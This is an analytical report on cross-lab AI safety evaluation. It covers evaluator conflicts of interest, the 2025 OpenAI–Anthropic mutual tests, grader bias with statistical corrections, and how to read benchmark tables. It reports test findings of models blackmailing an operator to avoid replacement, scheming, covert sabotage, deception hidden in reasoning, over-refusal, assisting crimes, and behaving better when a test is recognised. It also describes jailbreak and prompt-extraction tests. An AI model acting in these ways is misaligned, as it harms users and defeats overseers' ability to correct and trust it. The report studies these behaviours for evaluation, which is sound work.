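People involved in the standard answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman then criticised in a second post on December 3, 2026. The Forum has had very little time to respond to the second post. It had already gone further on ownership in its September letter, where it said embedded evaluators shouldn't be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which includes competitors. It isn't clear whether a 5% stake would count as ownership, and labs and evaluators don't have to follow the letter.

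### How the published rules compare

| Rules | What they exclude | How they treat competitors |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Control by the tested lab | Evaluators disclose a competitor's stake and staff who currently work for one |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Ownership or governance by frontier labs, other significant business with them, and pay that depends on findings | The same limits apply to every frontier lab |
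| Anthropic's criteria | Equity in the tested lab, and financial or operational dependence on it | The equity rule doesn't cover shares in a competitor |
| Apollo Research's norms | Pay that depends on findings, and outside grants or investments from labs it evaluates or expects to evaluate | A competitor can't invest if Apollo expects to evaluate it too |
| Transluce's policy | Editorial control by funders, and equity in any frontier developer held by Transluce itself | Transluce discloses funding from immediate competitors and their employees |

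The Forum's letter has the broadest limits on ownership and business ties, while Transluce's policy gives readers the most information about money. A good standard would combine the two and add a longer employment check. Anthropic's criteria deal mainly with the risk that an evaluator will be too lenient with the company. A lab that wants the public to believe its results naturally worries about this, but when hiring an evaluator it also has to ask which competitor might benefit.

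The evaluators have their own interests in these rules. The AI Evaluator Forum wants labs to give evaluators employee-like access, protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Each request has good reasons behind it, but also benefits the Forum's members. Labs also benefit from rules that let them vet and monitor evaluators.

Contracts will have to fill the remaining gaps. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each agreement cover access rights, information handling, independence and legal protection for the evaluator. An accreditation body modelled on the accounting regulator could add cooling-off periods. It would also have the power to punish breaches, unlike a voluntary standard or an evaluator's own policy. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

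### An evaluator that a competitor partly owns

Suppose a lab called Alder owns 15% of an evaluator and has a seat on its board. A competing lab, Birch, wants the evaluator to find out whether Birch's training rewards deception. The evaluator would need access to Birch's training records, which are among Birch's most valuable secrets.

Under AEF-1, the evaluator could do the work if it disclosed Alder's stake. The Forum's letter would probably exclude the evaluator, because a board member helps govern a company. Anthropic's equity rule wouldn't apply, since the evaluator owns no part of Birch. Apollo's policy would have barred the evaluator from taking Alder's money if it expected to test Alder's models too.

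Birch shouldn't settle for disclosure, because Alder, through its seat on the evaluator's board, could learn from the contract alone that Birch was about to train a new model. Alder would have to give up the seat and any right to information about work for other labs. The evaluator would have to leave Birch's records on Birch's machines and choose staff who own no Alder shares and aren't discussing jobs with Alder. A second evaluator could also repeat a random sample of the tests, as engineers did with the pollution audits in Gujarat.

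These measures would prevent most leaks, but the evaluator's managers might still hope that Alder would invest again or buy the company, which could give them a reason to report harshly on Birch. Birch would do better to give this job to someone else and use the part-owned evaluator for tests on released models, which outsiders can repeat. If Alder owned most of the evaluator, Birch should treat it as part of Alder, regardless of any firewall it promised.

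### An evaluator that works inside two labs

Suppose a non-profit has twelve people who can do embedded work, and both Alder and Birch want to host them. Neither lab owns or funds the non-profit, so it passes all the equity rules. AEF-1's job question doesn't clearly cover this case, because people who work in a competitor's offices aren't necessarily working *for* the competitor. A ban on working at two labs would stop the arrangement if it applied to the whole organization, but would only divide the staff between the labs if it applied to individuals.

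Dividing the staff is the sensible option. Each lab would get a team of six with its own manager, computers and messaging system, and nobody would switch teams until six months after finishing. The drawback is that each lab gets only half of the expertise, so if only one of the twelve understands monitoring software well, one lab has to do without that person.

Someone also has to compare the two labs, since comparison is one of the main benefits of using the same evaluator. One or two senior staff could do this using reports that each lab had already checked for trade secrets, without seeing the raw records. Their comparison would be less detailed, and a lab might remove something important by calling it a trade secret.

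It's harder to decide what to do when one evaluation team learns of a good safety method. Say the team evaluating Alder sees a monitoring method that catches twice as many misbehaving AI agents as Birch's does. If the evaluator recommends it to Birch, the public is safer, but Alder loses exclusive use of a method it paid to develop. The contracts should state which safety methods the evaluator may pass on and when it needs permission. Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. If Birch adopted a similar method a month later, Alder might suspect a leak, but labs often arrive at the same idea separately.

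### Knowledge that people can't unlearn

A firewall cannot make someone forget a competitor's method. American courts face the same problem when a company's lawyers see a competitor's secret technical documents in a patent case. In 2010 an appeals court repeated an earlier court's warning that people find it very difficult to suppress what they have learned, even with the best intentions. Courts can limit those lawyers' later work, for example by barring them from drafting patents on the same technology for a year or two.

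Evaluators could agree to a similar limit. Someone who had studied how one lab trains its models would not work on training at any other lab for a year, but could take a different job there. This would restrict them less than a full waiting period, although a California court might still refuse to enforce it.

Waiting helps because methods go out of date. If a secret loses half its value every four months, a one-year wait leaves an eighth of that value. Knowledge of what failed may last longer. An evaluator who learns that one lab wasted six months on a training method could save a future employer the same six months by advising against it. Logs and code comparisons would not reveal this, because the new employer would never try the method.

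AI agents might reduce the problem by doing some of the reading. An evaluator could run them on the lab's own machines, let only their conclusions out, and then delete everything they had saved. But agents can miss or misreport things, so people would still have to read some of the evidence before vouching for the result, and they would remember what they had read.

It's also unclear who should check that a firewall works. At present evaluators mostly police themselves, and labs police the evaluators they host. METR published its two security incidents voluntarily, but it believed that neither had exposed anything sensitive. An evaluator that discovered a leak from one lab to another might lose both labs' trust by reporting it. Contracts should require evaluators to report leaks within a few days, and make the penalty for hiding a leak much larger than for having one.

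## Running a fair test on a competitor's model

A lab can run an unfair test even when its testers are separate from its product teams. The best evidence of how this happens comes from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, along with many of the flaws in their own methods.

### The 2025 exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests in June and early July 2025 and published separate reports on August 27. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab ran the same tests on its own models for comparison. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a chain of thought before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly. The Claude models can do either, and OpenAI left reasoning on for most tests.

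All six models were already on sale. OpenAI queried Claude through Anthropic's public API, and both labs relaxed some of their outer safeguards. Anthropic left out o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3, because it was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports", according to its report, quoted in VentureBeat. By the time the reports came out, both labs had begun to replace the tested models, OpenAI with GPT-5 and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.1.

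Each lab put the other's models in difficult, artificial situations to find out what they might do if they had the chance. Neither tried to estimate how often the models cause harm in ordinary use. Both labs mostly used tests they had already developed for their own models.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), false statements and scheming | Help with misuse, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and sabotage |
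| Method | Mostly fixed sets of prompts, plus 13 simulated work settings designed with Apollo Research | Thousands of conversations run by Claude-based agents, plus scenarios built by hand |
| Grading | Auto-graders, with some checking by hand | Mostly Claude models |

### OpenAI's results for Claude

Claude did best on conflicting instructions. A company that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions in a "system message", and the model should follow them even if a user asks it not to. In one test, OpenAI put a password in the system message and tried to get the model to reveal it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. They also came first in long conversations where the user kept pushing the model to break its instructions, a little ahead of o3 and further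 ahead of the others.

The hallucination tests asked for facts about real people and for short answers to obscure questions, with no access to the web. The Claude models made few false statements but refused to answer up to 70% of the time. The refusal rate varied by topic. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both refused about a third of the short questions about history, but Opus 4 refused 62% of those about music and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. In the test about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more false statements. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning, did best of all. In *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that OpenAI's models should probably refuse more questions and Anthropic's should answer more.

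For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for a total of roughly 1,200 prompts per model. All four reasoning models resisted most of the attempts. The two from OpenAI scored slightly higher than the Claude models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much worse than all four. In a second test, each model played a maths tutor who mustn't give away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off was one of the two best models and did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on.

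OpenAI ran each of the 13 scheming scenarios 100 times per model. One scenario offered the model a restricted tool if it promised a supervisor not to use it, then gave it a strong reason to break the promise. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least on average, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning schemed more. A model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 7.7%, about the same as a model that schemed in 8% of runs in every scenario. To distinguish such cases, OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed, schemed in less than 5% of runs, and schemed in less than half of runs.

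### Anthropic's results for OpenAI's models

Anthropic rated o3 as better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most of what it measured, meaning that o3 behaved more as its developers and users would want. But it said that o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude ...", according to VentureBeat.

The models differed most in how they handled misuse. Simulated users asked for help with serious crimes, such as making illegal drugs or planning attacks, and the system message encouraged the model to comply. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than o3 or the Claude models did, often after just a direct request. Opus 4 resisted better but sometimes gave in, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

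Other results were less flattering to Claude. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to endorse a simulated user's delusions after initially pushing back. Opus 4 was also slightly more likely than the others to report its simulated employer for large-scale crimes. Anthropic also tested for "quasi-spiritual new-age proclamations", and eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that OpenAI's models made fewer of them than Claude did. But o3 wrongly refused about 4% of requests in extreme cases, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4.

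In the self-preservation tests, every model sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being replaced. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. So o4-mini was worse than o3 on misuse but better on blackmail, and any overall ranking of the two depends on how the evaluator weights each.

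The sabotage test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can secretly complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, mainly because they were better at long tasks. Once Anthropic adjusted for that, OpenAI's o4-mini looked relatively effective at sabotage. Either company could have embarrassed the other by publishing only the figures that suited it, which were the adjusted ones for Anthropic and the raw ones for OpenAI. Both measures are legitimate. The raw rate better reflects how much damage a model could do, while the adjusted rate better reflects whether it is particularly good at avoiding detection.

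Anthropic concluded that it wasn't acutely worried about any of the models causing a catastrophe through sabotage or loss of control. It was somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

### How unfairness gets in by accident

OpenAI's auto-grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on those of OpenAI's models. Researchers read many of the answers it had failed in the main jailbreak test and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader could recognise a blunt refusal, but it often failed answers that steered the request towards something harmless. In one example, a simulated landlord wanted help disguising discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 passed by refusing outright, while Opus 4 failed even though its answer, a list of lawful criteria for choosing tenants, was at least as useful. A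 lab develops its grader mostly on its own models' answers, so the grader will probably be worse at judging styles of refusal that are rare in those answers.

The choice of prompts worked in Claude's favor. For the test of long conversations, people at OpenAI had found prompts that beat particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed the same prompts to Claude. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's strong result was partly to be expected for this reason. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 50 out of 1,000 prompts, with no connection between the failures. If testers repeat the test with only the 50 prompts that beat the first model, the first will fail all 50 and the second will fail two or three. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect is usually smaller. It can also reverse, because a lab that finds a successful attack may train its next model to resist it.

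OpenAI had also developed nearly all its scheming scenarios by looking for ones on which its own smaller reasoning models did badly, yet it found almost no difference between the two labs' models. If the scenarios were unusually hard for OpenAI's models, a neutral set might have made Claude look worse by comparison, but nobody has measured the size of this effect.

Anthropic's harness may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Most of Anthropic's tests handled tools through plain text, in a way that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice for its API. Some also relied on "prefill", where the tester writes the first words of the model's answer, which OpenAI doesn't let outside users do. Changing only the harness can move one model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on some tasks. Anthropic had also designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known habits in mind. That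 could have made them especially likely to provoke bad behavior from Claude, or Anthropic could already have trained Claude out of its worst reactions to similar situations.

Treating both models identically can still be unfair. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude doesn't have. OpenAI left it out of the maths tutor test so that all the models would get the same instructions. When it added the message back, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to more than 0.75. Leaving it out was reasonable for a comparison under the same conditions, but a customer choosing between the products would want to know how each performs when properly set up.

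The scoring rule matters most when models make different trade-offs. Suppose one model answers 30 out of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. Both are right half the time when they answer. In OpenAI's test of short questions, o3 and the Claude models also had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers as each other.

| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Bold model | Winner |
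|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest wrong answers | 15 | 50 | Cautious |
| Most right answers | 15 | 50 | Bold |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 0 | 0 | Tie |

A lab that knows its own model tends to answer rather than refuse can sincerely believe that correct answers matter most. OpenAI reported refusals, errors and correct answers, so readers could apply whichever scoring rule they preferred.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead a grader. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception when it deceived. A grader that searched the reasoning for admissions would catch o3 more often, even if both models deceived equally often. The comparison is even harder if the tester can read only one model's reasoning. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it had the full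 chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5, according to its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

Anthropic also used Claude as a grader, which could have biased the scores because AI graders may prefer their own outputs. Claude ran and summarised many of the conversations too, so a blind spot in Claude could have affected which behaviors Anthropic looked for as well as how it scored them.

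### Correcting a grader's mistakes

Grading errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose two models each give an unsafe answer 2% of the time, and the grader catches every one. It also wrongly fails 1% of the first model's safe answers and 3% of the second's. The measured failure rates are then:

- First model: 2% + (1% × 98%) = 2.98%, or about 3%
- Second model: 2% + (3% × 98%) = 4.94%, or about 5%

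The second model seems to fail about two-thirds more often, even though the two are equally safe. The grader is right at least 97% of the time on both models, so a lab could truthfully call it highly accurate and still publish a misleading comparison.

Statisticians have a correction for this, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders. Let *m* be the measured failure rate, *c* the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly fails. The measured rate combines real failures and false alarms:

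*m = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)*

Solving for the true rate gives:

*true rate = (m − f) / (c − f)*

For the first model, that is (2.98% − 1%) / (100% − 1%) = 2%. For the second, it is (4.94% − 3%) / (100% − 3%), which is also 2%.

The correction works only if the tester measures the grader's errors separately for each model. If the tester uses an average false-alarm rate of 2% for both models, the corrected rates come out at 1% and 3%, and the second model looks three times as dangerous as the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates across models assumes the grader behaves the same way on each. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is a bad assumption for models from different labs.

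People have to grade some of the answers themselves to estimate those error rates, and they usually grade too few. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful behavior by AI agents, used GPT-5 mini to grade 875 answers from each of ten models made by five developers. A check of 105 of the 8,750 answers found that the grader agreed substantially with human judgement but often mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones. That is only about ten answers per model. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of a model's safe answers, a sample of ten safe answers has a 74% chance of containing no such error.

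A larger random sample helps, but it takes a lot of reading. A checker who read 100 safe answers from each model in the earlier example would expect to find one error for the first and three for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers from each, the checker would expect 10 and 30 errors, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

Reading every answer the grader fails takes less work. If each model gives 1,000 answers, the grader in the example will fail about 30 from the first model and 49 from the second. A person could read all 79 in a day or so and find 20 real failures for each model, which removes the false difference without a formula.

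Reading only the failed answers won't reveal failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that graders for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of failure patterns. In one batch, the grader reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can't correct for this, because it never gives a true rate above zero when the measured rate is zero.

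Checkers therefore also need to read a random sample of the answers the grader passed. If they read 300 from a model and find no missed failures, they can be about 95% confident that the grader missed failures in no more than 1% of the answers it passed. For the first model, which had about 970 passed answers, 1% would be nearly ten missed failures, about half as many as the 20 the grader caught. A lab that wants to compare models with very low failure rates has to either read far more answers or admit that it can't tell which model is safer.

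### A procedure for two competing labs

1. Fix the tests before running them. The labs write down the prompts, settings, number of runs, scoring rule and main comparison. A lab that wants to keep its questions secret can give the other a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a question.
2. Balance the prompts. The testers find equal numbers by attacking each lab's models, or write them without trying them on either. They report the results for each group separately.
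3. Let the other lab tune the harness for its own model. It gets practice tasks that won't appear in the test, and as much time and computing as the tester spent on its own model. The tester then runs each model in both the shared harness and the tuned one.
4. Check the grader by hand on both models. Someone from each lab grades the same answers separately, with the models' names removed, and a third person settles disagreements. The tester reads all the failures and a random sample of the passes, and corrects each model's score using that model's own error rates.
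5. Exchange drafts. The tester includes the transcripts behind its main findings, so that the developer can point out factual errors. The tester decides what to change and keeps a list of the changes.
6. Publish both reports on the same day. They include any tests that broke down or that the labs dropped, with the reasons.

OpenAI and Anthropic followed some of these practices in 2025. They published at the same time, and OpenAI read enough answers to find its grader's errors. But it found them after it had the scores, and it described the errors without publishing a corrected score. A check before the main run would have given it time to improve the grader.

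Harness tuning is the easiest step to abuse. A developer could add an instruction telling the model to behave with special care, and the test would measure a version that no customer uses. The labs should let the developer change how the model receives tools, stores notes and recovers from errors, but limit the safety instructions to those that ordinary customers get by default. Testing the model in the shared harness as well would expose any suspiciously large improvement from tuning.

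OpenAI said that shared harnesses and more standard methods would make future exchanges easier, and suggested that government institutes could help. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. The UK institute built its own harness on top of Petri and used it to test models from both labs. Any lab can inspect Petri's code and propose changes, which OpenAI couldn't do with a private Anthropic harness, though a tool from one competitor still isn't automatically neutral.

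Fixing everything in advance would also rule out some of the most useful work. In one of Anthropic's methods, an AI agent looked for problems wherever seemed promising. It ran 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic argued that no single team can explore all the scenarios worth testing. The labs should keep such open-ended work but report it separately. If it turns up something alarming, the tester can write a fixed test for that behavior and run it on both labs' models before comparing them.

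Checking those investigations by hand could mean reading 5,000 turns for each model, since each had 50 conversations of 100 turns. It is probably more realistic to read a random tenth of the conversations in full, along with every passage that supports a published claim. Sonnet 4 introduced itself as Claude in one of OpenAI's tests. Software can delete the name, but the writing style may still reveal which lab made the model.

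The procedure can't do much about models that recognise a test. Both o3 and Opus 4 sometimes remarked in their reasoning that they might be in one, and a model that recognises a test may behave better as a result. The UK institute found that models could barely distinguish ordinary coding tasks in its harness from real use, but when asked, two Claude models could pick out the scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotage. If one lab's model recognises tests more often than the other's, that alone may explain its better score. Labs should at least report how often each model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, which requires equal access to the models' reasoning.

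### What one exchange can't show about bias

Both labs published results that favored their competitor, including some that could have hurt their own sales. Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own flagship model, and OpenAI discounted much of its own models' lead in the jailbreak test. OpenAI also criticized Claude for refusing too much, and Anthropic described serious misuse problems in three of OpenAI's four models. This is good evidence that competitors can produce useful findings about each other.

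It is much weaker evidence of how biased the labs were. Neither lab had to take part, and a lab that expected humiliating results or planned to treat its competitor unfairly would have had good reason to stay out. The two labs that took part may therefore be unusually willing to be fair. They also chose their own tests, and readers can't know which others they considered and left out.

The stakes were also low, because both labs were replacing the models and no launch depended on the results. Anyone with an account could repeat many of the tests, though not those that needed relaxed safeguards, so an unfair claim would have been risky. These restraints would all be weaker in a test of an unreleased model whose launch date depended on the outcome.

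The exchange also lacked a neutral measurement, because no outside evaluator ran the same tests on the same six models under the same conditions. The labs used different tests, so readers can't compare the two reports to work out how much each lab favored itself.

A better design would have both labs run the same tests on both models. Suppose an invented lab, Alder, finds that its own model fails 3% of the time and that the model from another invented lab, Birch, fails 5%. Birch finds that Alder's model fails 5% of the time and its own fails 3%. Alder's model is 2 points better in Alder's results and 2 points worse in Birch's, a disagreement of 4 points. If chance can't explain the disagreement, it is the labs' combined bias in favor of their own models. The figure doesn't show how much of the bias belongs to each lab, but if both are equally biased, the models are equally safe.

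This design wouldn't detect whether labs went easy on each other. If Alder and Birch each overlooked half the failures in both models, their reports would agree perfectly and understate the danger by half. Only outside re-checks like those in Gujarat would reveal the missed failures.

Repeating the exchange would also help, because chance errors would average out over the years, while a lab's bias toward itself would tend to persist. Nicholas Carlini, then a safety researcher at Anthropic, told Zeff that the company wanted to do such work more regularly. But eWeek reported that Anthropic also said such joint tests would remain rare.

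## Reading the scores a lab publishes for a competitor's model

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models in 2025, but labs mostly test competitors' models without such an agreement. When a lab launches a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's scores with those of competitors' public models. The lab runs some of these tests itself and copies other scores from elsewhere. Competitors get no chance to suggest settings or correct mistakes beforehand, and the lab publishes the table at launch, when it most wants its own model to look good.

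To judge such a table, a reader can ask five questions in this order:

1. Who wrote the test? The author chose the tasks and may have developed them on one lab's models.
2. Who ran it? One table can mix the lab's own runs, the competitor's published figures and runs by the benchmark's makers.
3. Which harness and settings did each model get? Settings include the exact version, the reasoning effort, the tools and the number of attempts.
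4. Who or what graded the answers?
5. Has anyone without a stake in the result repeated the test?

The number of attempts each model gets can change which model ranks first. In February 2025 xAI published a chart of results on a maths competition that put its Grok 3 model ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini. Grok 3's score was based on its most common answer over 64 attempts, but the chart left out o3-mini's score under the same rule. o3-mini at its high setting beat Grok 3 on first attempts. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

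OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the harness to the claim. To show the most a model can do, a tester should use the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably choose. To show that one model beats another, the tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a few standard ones chosen beforehand. For coding tests, OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as the shared harness. Anyone can inspect its code, but a competitor might reasonably object because OpenAI trains its models to work the way Codex does.

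### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, whose founders also run an AI company, writes the games and runs the official tests. It reports top scores only on unpublished tasks, which are harder for labs to train on, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

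In ARC Prize's December 2026 results, the harness decides which model leads. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | None reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The reason for the gap became clear in July, when OpenAI investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise old messages instead of losing them, its score on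 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize answered that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. A shared harness can still suit one lab's models better than another's. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older, OpenAI-style interface without features that Claude's interface already offered.

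ARC Prize now publishes scores from both a standard harness and an adapted one. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapted score suits someone choosing a product, but the standard score shows more of what comes from the model itself.

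Reasoning effort also mattered, but only on the standard harness. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it tried six effort settings on each harness. The adapted scores all fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, while the standard ones ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. A lab could have truthfully printed any of the twelve figures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both of its headline figures the same day. Anyone who compares the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% is comparing scores from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a huge improvement in a few months.

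The most useful missing number is Fable 5.2's score with a harness adapted to Claude, which would probably be high. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported about 99% for two older Claude models and 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the games were public and the researchers reran the worst ones with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. But they suggest that Claude also gains a lot from a good harness. OpenAI's 100% and Anthropic's 81.2% are therefore weak evidence of which model would score higher if each had its developer's best setup.

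### Anthropic's Remote Labor Index figures

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Scale AI, which is 49% owned by Meta, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety released the test in October 2025. Anthropic didn't write it, and Meta has little reason to favor Anthropic over OpenAI.

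Anthropic doesn't say on its product page who ran the tests behind any of these three figures. For its methods, it refers readers to the system card, the long technical report that accompanies the model. In the same table, it marks a robotics test as run internally but has no such note for the Remote Labor Index. The index's makers were probably involved, since they keep most of the projects private and use human graders, but that alone isn't enough to treat the figures as independent.

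The settings don't seem to favor Fable. Anthropic notes that Fable ran at high effort, while the other models ran at the highest effort available. Chance can't explain Fable's lead over Astra either. The original test had 240 projects, and the percentages match 99 successes for Fable and 50 for Astra. With that many projects, chance would typically move the difference by about 4 percentage points, and the actual difference is over 20. Opus 5.5 leads Astra by only one project, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

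Other rows in Anthropic's table are harder to use:

- On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%. A footnote says that each lab's scores come from different tasks, so the comparison is close to worthless.
- On a computer-use test, OSWorld, Anthropic gives GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. OpenAI's own announcement gives it 72.6%. Anthropic used part of version 2.1 and OpenAI used version 2.0, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Anthropic was being generous.
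- Three rows have no competitor's score at all, and Gemini 4 Carbon has none in seven of the fourteen.

Nobody has published a neutral repeat of the Remote Labor Index comparison, but outsiders have tested similar skills. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, but found it bad at software engineering. Both tests used OpenAI's newer model and different tasks, so neither contradicts Anthropic's figures. But they show that Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects doesn't make it the best model for paid work in general.

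### AI graders that favor their own family

On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in Anthropic's table, the grading method changes which model leads. When graders check the work against a list of requirements, Gemini 4 Carbon slightly beats Opus 5.5, by 61.8% to 61.2%. In the table's Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head judgements, Opus leads by 1800 to 1611. That gap implies that a judge would prefer Opus's work about three times out of four. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that tests in which a judge evaluates the finished work are among the few on which Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2.

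If the judge is an AI model, it may prefer its own answers or those of related models. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues measured this in 2023 by comparing AI judges with human ones. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early Claude model about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. Zheng and colleagues warned that they had too little data to be sure of the effect.

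Later studies have tried to separate bias from good judgement, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is right. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Most of the stronger models' preference for their own work was justified. But when a model had answered incorrectly, it often still preferred its own answer to another model's correct one. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this bias.

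Two other studies found bias that accuracy doesn't explain. Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared nine AI judges with human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company. José Pombal and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to check answers against lists of requirements, some of which software could verify. Judges were up to 50% more likely to mistakenly pass an answer that had failed a requirement if the answer was their own, so an error rate of 10% might rise to 15%. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

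Dani Roytburg and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the earlier evidence of self-preference is weaker than it looks. A judge that can't solve a hard question often picks a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. If that answer is its own, the choice looks like favoritism. The researchers therefore compared how often judges wrongly chose their own answers with how often they wrongly chose another model's. Across more than 37,000 questions, only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

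Some judge models favor their own answers and others don't, so readers can't assume a standard correction. A 10-point effect would be the worst case, but many labs claim first place by less than that. The easiest safeguard is for the lab to have a second model, from another lab, grade the same answers, and to publish both sets of scores. Distillation complicates this because judges also favor models trained on their outputs, as Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) found. A Claude grader might therefore give an unearned advantage to a Chinese model distilled from Claude.

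### Safety comparisons with a lab's own tools

Safety comparisons depend more on graders than most capability tests do, because tests for deception or flattery often have no answer key. Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, uses one AI model to play the user and another to score the conversation. In October 2025 Anthropic ran it on 14 models from several labs with 111 starting scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.

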